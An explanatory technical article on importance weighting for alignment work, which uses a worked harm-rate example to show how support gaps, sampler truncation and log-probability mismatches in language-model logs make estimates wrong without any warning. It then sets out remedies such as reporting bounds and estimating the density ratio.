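# Importance weighting in AI alignment: its uses and its silent failures

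## What an importance weight is and when it is valid

Importance weighting is a statistical method for estimating a property of one probability distribution, the target distribution P, with data from another, the sampling distribution Q. Each data point is multiplied by an importance weight, which is its probability under P divided by its probability under Q. The weight is below one for points that are more common under Q than under P, and above one for points that are less common. The weighted average then estimates what a plain average would be on data from P.

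Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, often have data from an old system when they need to make a decision about a new one. Human judgements of a model's answers are expensive, and by the time a developer has enough of them, the model has changed. Usage logs likewise record how people used the previous system. Reweighting the old data is appealing because it costs almost nothing compared with collecting new data, but it can produce a badly wrong estimate with a small error bar.

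### Origins

Importance sampling came out of post-war nuclear physics. In *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, Andral (2022) found the classical formula in a report by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation dated 14 June 1949. A paper by Gerald Goertzel followed a week later, and Andral found nothing earlier in print. Kahn and Goertzel belonged to a group studying how thick shields weaken neutron and gamma radiation. Few simulated particles cross a thick shield, so Kahn and his colleagues steered the particles into the regions that mattered and used weights to correct the distortion. They first called this "quota sampling"; Kahn credited Goertzel with the name "importance sampling".

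Survey statisticians had been doing something similar for years. Andral reproduces a 1950 footnote in which the statistician W. Edwards Deming points out that social scientists already knew the method as sampling with probability proportional to size. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) gave the survey version its standard form, in which each respondent is weighted in inverse proportion to their chance of selection. Kloek and van Dijk (1978) brought the technique into Bayesian econometrics, and Shimodaira (2000) brought it into the training of predictive models whose inputs in use differ from those in training.

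The shield physicists could choose Q, and a good choice can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. In *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods*, Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas (2024) estimate the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4. About 10,000 draws give a stable answer if they are concentrated beyond 4, whereas ordinary draws require around a million. A pollster with a lopsided sample or an alignment researcher with last year's preference data cannot choose Q, and weighting then usually reduces precision.

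### The identity and a worked example

Let f(x) be whatever one wants to average, such as whether output x is harmful. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) changes nothing, so

E_P[f] = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) · f(x) = E_Q[w f], where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. The estimator averages w(x) f(x) over n independent draws from Q. Its expected value is exactly E_P[f], and its variance is the variance of w f under Q, divided by n.

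Suppose a developer has logs from a pilot in which 90% of requests were routine, 9% sensitive and 1% hazardous. The developer expects the mix after general release to be 50% routine, 30% sensitive and 20% hazardous. The model does harm in 1% of routine cases, 5% of sensitive ones and 50% of hazardous ones.

| Kind of request | Share in logs (Q) | Share after release (P) | Weight (P/Q) | Harm rate | Contribution to harm under P |
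|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.556 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Sensitive | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Hazardous | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |

A plain average of the logs gives a harm rate of 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0185. The true rate after release is 0.12, more than six times as high. The weighted average is 0.90 × 0.556 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 3.33 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.12, which matches the true rate.

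That is the expected value. An actual log of 1,000 requests will contain about ten hazardous ones, of which about five end in harm. Each of those five has a weight of 20, so together they contribute 100 of the 120 weighted harms. If the log instead contained six hazardous requests, three of which ended in harm, the estimate would drop to about 0.08. The standard error is 0.045, compared with 0.010 for 1,000 requests drawn from P.

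### What has to be true

A distribution's support is the set of outcomes to which it gives non-zero probability, and Q's support has to include every outcome that contributes to the answer. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, states the condition as Q(x) > 0 wherever f(x)P(x) is not zero. Requiring Q(x) > 0 wherever P(x) > 0 is safer, because it works for any f. If the pilot had barred hazardous requests, the weighted estimate would have settled at 0.02 however long the logs grew, because they would have contained no hazardous requests to weight. Meeting the condition is not enough in practice, because a Q that gives hazardous requests a one-in-a-billion chance meets it but has almost no coverage, meaning probability where P concentrates.

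The developer also has to know the ratio. For two language models, the developer can calculate it by dividing the probabilities that the models assign to the same text. Nobody has such a formula for two populations of users, so the developer must estimate the ratio from samples or assume it. Any error in the ratio can bias the final estimate. If the developer believed that hazardous requests made up 2% of the pilot when the real share was 1%, their weight would be 10 instead of 20 and the estimate would be 0.07. Collecting more logs would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

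The variance must also be finite, which shared support does not guarantee. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, work out the case of two normal distributions. Both have positive density on the whole real line, so the support condition holds, but the average squared weight is infinite unless Q's variance exceeds half of P's. If Q's tails are too thin, enormous weights turn up too rarely to average out, and the usual error-bar formula is no longer justified. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its variance is finite whenever the support condition holds. Even then, an accurate estimate can take more samples than is practical to collect.

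The last requirement is that each input leads to the same outcomes as before, because reweighting corrects only the mix of inputs. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the formal version, which they credit to Shimodaira. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs x changes, so P(x) ≠ Q(x), but the distribution of the outcome y given the input stays the same, so P(y|x) = Q(y|x). This shared factor cancels from the ratio P(x, y)/Q(x, y), leaving P(x)/Q(x).

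If the hazardous requests after release come from more skilful people, who succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the true harm rate rises to 0.18. The weighted estimate stays at 0.12, and no number computed from the weights changes, because the weights depend on x alone. The same thing happens if y is a human rating and the raters' standards have changed since the pilot.

### Self-normalisation, effective sample size and distance

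The plain estimator has an awkward habit in small samples. Take ten logged requests, nine of them routine and harmless and one hazardous and harmful. The weighted harms come to 20, and dividing by ten gives a harm rate of 200%. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead:

Σ w(x) f(x) / Σ w(x).

The nine routine requests have a total weight of 5 and the hazardous one has a weight of 20, so the estimate is 20/25, or 0.8. This is still far off, but it is a possible harm rate. Self-normalisation also works when the ratio is known only up to a constant factor, since the factor cancels. However, it introduces some bias. For f between −1 and 1, Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas bound the bias by 2/n times the average squared weight, which is about 0.011 for the 1,000 logged requests. The actual bias is closer to 0.0014 and makes the estimate too low on average. The support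 condition is also stricter. Owen points out that Q must now be positive wherever P is, even where f is zero, because the denominator depends on those points too.

Practitioners usually judge a weighted sample by its effective sample size (ESS),

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

a rough count of how many unweighted points the sample is worth. It equals n when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single point carries everything. With 900 routine, 90 sensitive and 10 hazardous requests, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,278, so the ESS is about 190. On this measure the developer has lost four fifths of the data.

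*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the formula to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong. Kong wanted to approximate the number of direct draws from P that would match the weighted estimate's precision. That number depends on f, but the approximation leaves f out. In the harm-rate example, harm is concentrated where the weights are largest, so the 1,000 logged requests give only as much precision as about 65 direct draws, a third of what the ESS suggests. A high ESS is therefore useful information, but it does not guarantee a precise estimate.

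Behind the ESS lies a measure of how far apart P and Q are. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x) = E_Q[w²] − 1.

The weights average 1 under Q, so χ² is also their variance. Their average square, or second moment, is therefore 1 + χ², and the ESS is approximately n/(1 + χ²). In the example, χ² is 4.28, so the ESS is 1,000/5.28, or about 190, as before. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) build their theory in *Importance Sampling* around this second moment. They show that for bounded f, a sample much larger than 1 + χ² is enough for an accurate estimate.

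Machine-learning papers more often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) = E_P[log w],

which averages the logarithm of the weight and so reacts much less to a few huge values. It comes to 0.67 in the example. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that when log w varies little around its mean under P, a sample of roughly exp(KL) is both necessary and sufficient.

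The two measures can differ greatly. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, Q is 100 tosses of a fair coin and P is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give about 3,700 for exp(KL), give or take a factor of fifty, and about 2.8 million for 1 + χ². They consider the variance-based figure needlessly large, and for many choices of f it is. Their own rule gives little more than an order of magnitude. Owen calculated that reaching 95% confidence through one of their theorems would take 6.55 × 10¹² times exp(KL) draws. Both numbers are more useful for warning that a sample may be too small than for guaranteeing that it is large enough.

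### Language models and preference training

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_T) to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Researchers call a model, viewed as this kind of rule, a policy, which is why it is written π. To reuse an old policy's response as evidence about a new one, they multiply the ratios for all T tokens. Small differences compound, so if the new policy gives each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the probability the old one did, the weight is about 17,000. The variance of the weights tends to grow with response length for the same reason.

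A common way to teach such a model what people want is to use comparisons. A rater, human or AI, sees a prompt with two responses, a and b, and picks the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the rater prefers a with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). The rater therefore picks a half the time if the scores are equal, and about 88% of the time if a scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

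After that, the developer trains the policy against the reward model by reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Most versions subtract a penalty proportional to KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the initial policy. Some methods skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

The mismatch between P and Q is built into this procedure. The responses in the comparisons came from an earlier model, which is Q here, and the reward model has learned to tell good from bad among responses of that kind. Each update to the policy moves P further from Q. The penalty limits how far, using the same divergence, in the same direction, as the sample-size rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis. If a policy has moved 10 units of KL (in natural logarithms) from its starting point, then by their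 rule, estimating an average over the new responses takes roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000, of the old ones.

### Silent failures

An estimate fails silently when it is badly wrong but its error bar and the usual diagnostics show no problem. This can happen with the three kinds of request if the developer has 100 logged requests instead of 1,000. The chance that none of them is hazardous is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A typical log without hazardous requests has 91 routine requests and 9 sensitive ones, and gives an estimate near 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.02. The true value is 0.12, more than four standard errors away.

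The diagnostics for such a log are misleading. Its ESS is 51 out of 100, while the formula n/(1 + χ²) gives 19. The sample looks more reliable because the requests that mattered are missing from it. The average weight is 0.81 instead of the expected 1, but that would not look suspicious, because an average over 100 draws commonly differs from 1 by 0.2 in either direction.

Chatterjee and Diaconis found the same pattern with their coins. They set f equal to 1 everywhere, so the right answer was 1, and drew up to a million samples. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even at sample sizes where the estimate was wrong. They also proved that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will with high probability fall below it by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, whatever P and Q are. The sample size in the proof is enormous (around 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1),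 and the proof does not extend to self-normalised diagnostics, so the theorem is only an objection in principle. But the coin experiment shows that the problem also occurs at ordinary sample sizes.

More data will eventually fill in a missing region if Q gives it any probability. A wrong ratio or a changed harm rate gives just as little warning, but more data only narrows the error bar around the wrong value. Chatterjee and Diaconis considered replacing the variance test with an estimate of the KL divergence, but expected little from this because a diagnostic that relies on an accurate importance-sampling estimate is unlikely to reveal that the estimate is bad.

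## Checking that the data cover the target

Before calculating any weights, a practitioner has to check that the data include every kind of case that matters under the target distribution. Weighting cannot add a kind of case that is missing from the data, so the estimate omits it. When this happens, the usual diagnostics do not get worse, and several improve.

### A missing category

Suppose the pilot had turned away hazardous requests, so its logs contain 91% routine requests, 9% sensitive ones and no hazardous ones. The mix after release (50%, 30% and 20%) and the harm rates are as before. The weight for routine requests becomes 0.50/0.91 = 0.549, and the weight for sensitive requests stays at 3.33. The weighted average harm rate is 0.91 × 0.549 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 3.33 × 0.05 = 0.02, but the true rate is 0.12.

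The table compares what a developer can expect from 1,000 logged requests in the original pilot and in the restricted one.

| | Hazardous requests are 1% of logs | Hazardous requests absent |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate after release | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Plain weighted estimate | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Standard error of that estimate | 0.045 | 0.007 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| Effective sample size | 190 | 502 |
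| KL divergence computed from the weights | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Average weight | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The restricted log looks better on nearly every number in the table. Its standard error is six times smaller and its ESS is more than twice as large. The true KL divergence is infinite because P/Q has a zero denominator for hazardous requests, but a formula applied to the logged requests omits that term because the log contains no hazardous requests.

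Only the average weight reveals the problem. It should be 1, but here it is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the share of the target that the logs cover. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, proved that, in general, the expected average weight and the uncovered share of the target add up to 1. With 1,000 requests the average weight has a standard error of about 0.025, so a developer who checks it will see that something is wrong. Self-normalisation removes this clue, because dividing by the sum of the weights forces their average to 1. It also changes the estimate from 0.02 to 0.02/0.8 = 0.025, which is the correct harm rate for routine and sensitive requests alone.

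The plain estimator in effect gives the missing 20% of requests a harm rate of zero, and the self-normalised one gives them the average rate of the other 80%. If the developer counts harmless responses instead of harmful ones, the plain estimate of the harmless rate is 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.78, which implies a harm rate of 0.22. The same log and weights therefore give a harm rate of 0.02 or 0.22, depending on whether the developer scores harmful or harmless responses as 1. Sachdeva and colleagues found the same problem when they trained policies on logs with missing actions. Shifting all rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 doesn't change which policy is best, but it made the policies trained with plain weighting much worse.

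### Missing or merely rare

A category that Q rarely produces can look the same as one it never produces. The earlier log of 100 requests, for example, had a 37% chance of containing no hazardous ones. A category with share q needs roughly 3/q draws to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, so a 1% category needs about 300. If 1,000 requests include no hazardous ones, that is good evidence that the hazardous share is below 0.3%, but it doesn't prove that the share is zero.

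Epidemiologists call the support condition positivity. To estimate what would happen if everyone received a treatment, they weight each treated patient by the inverse of that patient's probability of treatment. This works only if every type of patient has some chance of being treated. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, separate deterministic violations, in which some types of patient could never have received the treatment, from stochastic ones, in which they could have but none in the sample did. Collecting more data can fix only the stochastic violations.

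In their example, all 15 people in one subgroup took the action under study. Perhaps nobody in that subgroup could have done otherwise, or perhaps 1% of them do otherwise, in which case a sample of 15 would miss them 86% of the time. The data are consistent with both explanations, and only background knowledge can help us tell which is right. For the developer, the pilot's access rules and filters are therefore better evidence of a gap than the log.

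Zivich and colleagues also show how software can hide the problem. A logistic regression never returns a probability of zero, so it gives the empty cell a small positive one. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave similar probabilities when each leaf of a tree had to hold at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it could return zero and make the estimator divide by zero. The crash is arguably better, because the analyst will notice it. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of intensive-care studies, found that 68% of the studies never mentioned positivity and only 25% reported a check for violations.

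Recommender-system researchers call the same problem deficient support. In a contextual bandit, a system sees a user, chooses an action such as showing an article, and observes the reward for that action only. To spare users, designers often give bad actions zero probability under the logging policy, the policy that chooses actions while the data are collected. Sachdeva and colleagues proved that the bias of the plain importance-weighted estimate then equals minus the reward the new policy would have collected from those actions.

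The bias does more damage to a developer who uses the estimates to choose among policies than to an epidemiologist, who usually evaluates a fixed treatment. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy spends 60% of its probability on unlogged actions that each earn −1, the estimate omits their −0.6 contribution and comes to −0.1. The two policies then tie, even with unlimited data. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate therefore tends to favor policies whose failures are missing from the log.

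### Why language models meet the condition without giving coverage

A language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. An exponential is never zero, so every token, and therefore every possible response, has a nonzero probability. If developers sample from the model without restriction, the support condition always holds.

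That helps little in practice. If a new model gives a certain kind of harmful response once in 100 times, and the old model gave it once in 10¹² times, a log of a million responses from the old model will almost certainly contain none. The expected average weight is still exactly 1, because about one such log in a million would contain a harmful response, with a weight of 10¹⁰. In nearly every other log, the average will be about 0.99, which is too close to 1 for anyone to question.

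The check on the average weight therefore suits data in which probabilities are either zero or well above it. Sachdeva and colleagues give a guarantee for this check that depends on the smallest non-zero probability. If that probability is 0.01, their formula requires about 7.4 million logged actions to estimate the uncovered share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case bound, but it grows with the inverse square of the smallest probability, so the guarantee is no help for tokens with a probability of one in a billion.

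Most developers do restrict sampling, and then even the formal condition fails. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probability of every other token to exactly zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. Researchers introduced nucleus sampling because the low-probability tail is unreliable and degrades the text, as *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) recounts.

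In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much this excludes. They checked, token by token, whether five open models could have produced the writer's choices in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles. Top-k ruled out 18% of the tokens at k = 10 and 8% at k = 50. Top-p ruled out 8% at p = 0.9 and 4% at p = 0.95. If exclusions were independent, a rate of 3.9% would leave a model able to produce only about 2% of 100-token passages. They caution that exclusions are probably not independent, so this figure only roughly indicates how quickly gaps add up. Changing the temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution without removing tokens, but software defaults can add a cut-off that the user didn't ask for.

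Truncation also makes the usual ratio wrong for tokens that do appear. If the sampler kept a set S of tokens, the probability of drawing a token from S was its softmax probability divided by the total for S. A developer who divides the new model's softmax probability by the old model's therefore uses the wrong denominator. The average weight for one token is then π_new(S)/π_old(S) instead of the correct π_new(S). If both models put 95% of their probability on S, the faulty average is exactly 1, which hides the 5% of the new model's probability that lies outside S.

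*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models with data from several sources, separates the two errors for a related quantity. One is ordinary sampling noise. The other comes from the mismatch between the truncated sampler and the probabilities used for scoring, and it does not depend on the number of samples. The paper also notes that with a token-level threshold of p, the missing share of whole responses is not necessarily 1 − p.

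The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which concerns agents that operate computers, addresses this problem by recording the tokens that the old sampler allowed at each step and rescaling the new model's probabilities over that set. This makes the ratio well defined, but it changes the target to the new model restricted to those tokens, so the result does not cover anything the new model would do outside them.

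### Three levels of weak support

A survey of fields from chemistry to language-model training by Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, sorts such problems into three levels:

- No coverage means that P gives positive probability to something that Q never produces, such as the hazardous requests in the restricted pilot. The data then determine only a range of possible answers.
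- Thin overlap means that Q reaches everything P does, but the ratio has no upper limit. A single correct answer exists and more data will approach it, though perhaps very slowly.
- Singular trajectories arise when P and Q, as distributions over whole sequences, have nothing in common, even if they look alike at each moment. The textbook case is a pair of continuous random motions with different volatilities. Either could be anywhere at a given time, but a complete path is jagged enough to identify which process produced it.

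These definitions fit language models imperfectly. With a finite vocabulary and a length limit, the ratio always has a maximum, so two unrestricted models do not count as thinly overlapping. But a maximum of 10¹⁰ or more is too large to be reassuring. For conversations with agents, Chen and colleagues place the user's unrecorded intentions at the level of singular trajectories, though this case seems closer to a ratio that nobody can calculate than to one that does not exist.

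They also argue that a gap at a single step makes the distributions over whole sequences singular, which is too strong. If each session consists of ten independent requests from the post-release mix, about 11% of sessions (0.8¹⁰) contain no hazardous request, and the restricted pilot could have produced all of those. At 50 requests the share falls to about one in 70,000, so for long sessions the practical conclusion is much the same.

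An analyst who mistakes no coverage for thin overlap will treat the problem as high variance and clip the weights, which cannot supply the missing data. In the restricted pilot, capping the weights at 2 moves the estimate from 0.02 to 0.014, further from the truth. The opposite mistake, treating rare cases as missing ones, discards usable information and makes the range wider than necessary.

### Narrowing the question or collecting more data

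The easiest response to a gap is to narrow the question. The developer can report a harm rate of 0.025 for routine and sensitive requests and state that these make up only 80% of the expected use. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, notes that this limits the conclusion to the part of the population with enough overlap. The narrower figure is the right one if the developer keeps blocking hazardous requests after release and the filter works.

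Sachdeva and colleagues tested a similar restriction, which lets the new policy take only logged actions. It did poorly, probably because it ruled out the best actions. They preferred to limit the total probability that a policy may put on unlogged actions, which they estimated from the average weight. This worked well, and unlike methods that predict the missing rewards with a regression model, it worked just as well when the researchers made that model worse.

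New data solve the problem directly, and they only need to cover what the old data lack. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) considers logs collected in batches, where the system chooses among actions 1, 2 and 3 in one batch and 1, 2 and 4 in the next, so the two batches together cover all four actions. Similarly, the developer could test the model on 100 hazardous requests. If half end in harm, the estimate becomes 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.012. This assumes that the developer knows the hazardous share will be 20% and that the test requests resemble the ones real users will send. Testing may also be costly or unethical where the missing actions could hurt someone, and actions are often missing from the data for that reason.

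### Reporting a range

Without new data, we can only give a range for the target average, which statisticians call partial identification. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits this average into a part that the data cover, which weighting can estimate, and a part that they do not, which only assumptions can limit. In the example, the covered part contributes 0.02. Because a harm rate must lie between 0 and 1, the missing 20% contributes between 0 and 0.20, so the true rate lies between 0.02 and 0.22. Counting harmful and harmless responses gave the same two numbers.

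More logs of the same kind will make the two bounds more precise, but the gap between them will never fall below 0.20, the share of the target that the logs don't cover. The bounds are narrow enough for a developer who can tolerate a harm rate of 0.25, but a developer whose limit is 0.05 needs data on hazardous requests.

Further assumptions narrow the range. If hazardous requests are at least as likely to end in harm as sensitive ones, the lower end rises to 0.03. Khan and colleagues concentrate on smoothness, the assumption that outcomes cannot change faster than some limit L as cases become less alike. If routine, sensitive and hazardous requests are each one step apart on a scale of severity, L must be at least 0.04, because the logged harm rates for routine and sensitive requests differ by that much. Setting L to 0.04 puts the hazardous harm rate between 0.01 and 0.09 and the overall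 rate between 0.022 and 0.038. This range is narrow, but it excludes the true overall rate of 0.12. L would have to be at least 0.45 to include it, and the log contains no evidence for a value that large.

Data can show that L is too small, but sometimes only with a large sample. Khan and colleagues tested their method on a yeast dataset, using a logging policy that never took actions with low estimated probability. With L = 2, the method produced a range in almost every run at sample sizes up to 5,000, but at 10,000 the fitted outcomes broke the limit in about 89% of runs. This test applies only to the region with data.

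### Generalised importance weighting

Often the old data cover part of the target and the developer can afford a small labelled sample from the target itself. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, designed a way to train classifiers in this situation. They first prove that if the target reaches beyond the training data, ordinary weighting understates the expected loss of every classifier, provided that the loss is always positive. Their method then works as follows:

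1. Train a one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that learns the outline of a single set of data, on the old data.
2. Use it to divide the small target sample into points inside the outline and points outside it. The share inside, α, estimates how much of the target the old data cover.
3. Estimate weights for the old data from the inside points, and multiply the weighted average loss by α.
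4. Add (1 − α) times the plain average loss on the outside points.

In one experiment, a classifier trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 3 had to tell odd digits from even ones in a test that used all ten digits. The target sample held 20 images. Ordinary weighting reached 80.5% accuracy, barely more than the 78.9% from training on those 20 images alone, while generalised weighting reached 95.2%. When the training digits were all red and the test digits were red, green or blue, ordinary weighting reached 39.5% and generalised weighting 93.9%. On a harder task with photographs, ordinary weighting reached 55.8%, generalised weighting 59.7%, and a method that aligns the two datasets' internal representations 60.9%.

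In the second step, wrongly treating a point as covered does more harm than wrongly treating it as uncovered. In the digit task with 20% of the training labels wrong, treating 70% of the uncovered points as covered cut accuracy from 94.6% to 86.8%. Treating 70% of the covered points as uncovered cut it only to 93.6%. When in doubt, it is therefore safer to assume that the old data do not cover a point.

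How much the old logs improve an estimate of the harm rate depends on which requests cause the harm. Suppose the developer labels 50 random requests after release, about ten of them hazardous. Combining them with the restricted pilot's logs in this way gives a standard error of about 0.042, hardly better than the 0.046 from averaging the 50 directly. The improvement is small because most of the harm comes from hazardous requests, and the old logs contain no information about those.

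## Obtaining the density ratio

If the logs cover the target, the developer next needs the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for every logged point. If P and Q both come from open models, the developer can compute both probabilities. If one comes from an open model and the other from human writing or a closed model that returns only text, the developer can compute only the open model's probability. If P and Q describe two populations of users, neither has a formula, so the developer has to learn the ratio from samples.

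When every request already has a label (routine, sensitive or hazardous) and only the mix of labels has changed, counting is enough. Each weight is the label's share of the target data divided by its share of the source data, as in the examples so far. Counting doesn't work for unlabelled prompts, because nearly all of them are unique.

### Two computable probabilities

The denominator of the weight should be the probability that the old sampler used, but logs often hold a different number. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, computes the log-probabilities it returns before applying the temperature, according to *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text*, a thread on its user forum. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises both to the power 1/0.7 and rescales them to 0.879 and 0.121. The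 log then shows 0.2 for a token that the sampler picked 12% of the time. If the target is the same model at temperature 1, that token's weight should be about 1.65, but the logged probability gives 1.

Truncation causes a similar error. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, point out that vLLM by default also returns log-probabilities from before truncation. A developer who compares the truncated sampler with the full model therefore gets a ratio of one for every token. The correct ratio is the share of probability that the sampler kept, which averaged 99% in one of their experiments. If the sampler kept exactly 99% at every token, a 200-token response should have a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.13. Wang and colleagues also surveyed training frameworks, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed the sampler, 7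 trained with an uncorrected mismatch of this kind. The remedy is to score responses at the sampler's temperature and rescale the probabilities over the tokens it kept.

Saved text also may not show which tokens the model sampled. A model might write "unhappy" as one token or as "un" followed by "happy", so a developer who tokenizes the text again may score a sequence that the model never sampled. Saving the token IDs solves this if both models share a vocabulary. If they don't, the probability of the text under each model is a sum over every way of splitting it into tokens, and scoring only the standard split underestimates it.

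Training and inference engines order and round their arithmetic differently, so they can compute different probabilities for the same tokens with the same parameters (*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *ScaleRLT*, Lu, Ni and Li (2026) recorded the log-probabilities of a model's tokens and then recomputed them. In 32-bit arithmetic, no token's log-probability differed by as much as 0.001. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, the largest difference was 0.45 in responses of 96 tokens and 1.6 in responses of 4,096 tokens. A difference of 1.6 changes a token's probability by a factor of about five. Their model runs its layers several times per token, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary models. Changing which requests shared a batch also changed the values.

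Some interfaces return log-probabilities for only the few most probable tokens. *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, another vLLM thread, suggests filling in a value such as −100 for the rest. In the denominator of a weight, this value multiplies the numerator by about 10⁴³, which is easy to notice. In the numerator, it makes the weight practically zero, so the response drops out of the estimate with little sign of an error.

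All these errors multiply across the tokens of a response. If every log-probability is off by 0.01 in the same direction, the weight of a 500-token response changes by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Independent errors of that size mostly cancel and change the weight by about 25%. Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this cancellation when the errors come from estimated log-ratios.

A quick test is to recompute the old model's log-probabilities and compare them with the logged values. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) lists metrics that verl, a reinforcement-learning library, reports for this purpose, including the average difference in log-probability and the variance of the per-token weights. But the recomputed and logged values will agree perfectly if both ignore the temperature. A second test catches this error by comparing the average of −log p over the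 sampled tokens with the entropy of the recorded probabilities, which is the expected value of −log p under those probabilities. The two should be close if the recorded probabilities are right. In the two-token example, the entropy is 0.50, but −log p averages 0.39 over tokens sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

### One computable probability

Suppose the logs come from a closed assistant and the target is an open model. The developer can compute only the open model's half of the ratio, but can draw as many samples from that model as the learning step needs. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) describes the general approach, which is to write the unknown distribution as the known one multiplied by a ratio r(x) and learn r from samples of both.

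Scientists do much the same when they can run a simulator but cannot compute the probability of its output. Chen and colleagues note that researchers in that field have documented overconfident results, so the learned ratio can be unreliable even with unlimited samples from one of the two distributions.

### The classifier method

Mix n_P samples from the target with n_Q samples from the logs, and train a classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that x came from the target. The correct value is the target's expected share of the samples at x:

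c(x) = n_P P(x) / (n_P P(x) + n_Q Q(x)).

Dividing this by 1 − c(x), the logs' share, cancels the denominator and leaves the odds, (n_P/n_Q) · P(x)/Q(x). The weight is therefore

w(x) = (n_Q/n_P) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

Suppose the developer has 1,000 logged requests and 500 from after release. About 10 of the logged requests and 100 of the later ones are hazardous. For a hazardous request, c is then 100/110, the odds are 10, and the weight is 2 × 10 = 20, as before. Leaving out the factor n_Q/n_P = 2 would halve every weight. Self-normalisation would hide that mistake but also make it harmless.

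The method works because the logistic loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, is lowest on average when c(x) equals the true share. With enough data, the ratio estimated from a flexible classifier will therefore approach the right one.

### Fitting the ratio directly

*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) advises against the obvious method of estimating P and Q separately and dividing, because estimating a density is hard when x has many dimensions. Dividing by the estimate of Q also magnifies its errors where Q is small.

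The ratio can be much simpler than the densities. If users in both populations paste in the same popular templates, P and Q both have sharp spikes at those texts, but the spikes cancel when one density is divided by the other. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (Holzmann and Meister, 2026) assumes only that the ratio is smooth, and its estimator converges at the best possible rate in a setting where no method can reliably recover the two densities.

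Estimating the density ratio can still require many samples. With ten features, and assuming only that the ratio changes at a limited rate, Holzmann and Meister's bound on the squared error shrinks with the sixth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many samples.

Sugiyama and colleagues proposed the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP). It models the ratio as a sum of bumps centred on target samples, since the ratio tends to be large there. It then chooses the heights of the bumps to maximise the average of log w(x) over the target samples, while keeping the average weight over the logged samples at 1. This brings w(x)Q(x) as close as possible to P(x) in KL divergence. The developer chooses the width of the bumps by comparing scores on held-out target samples.

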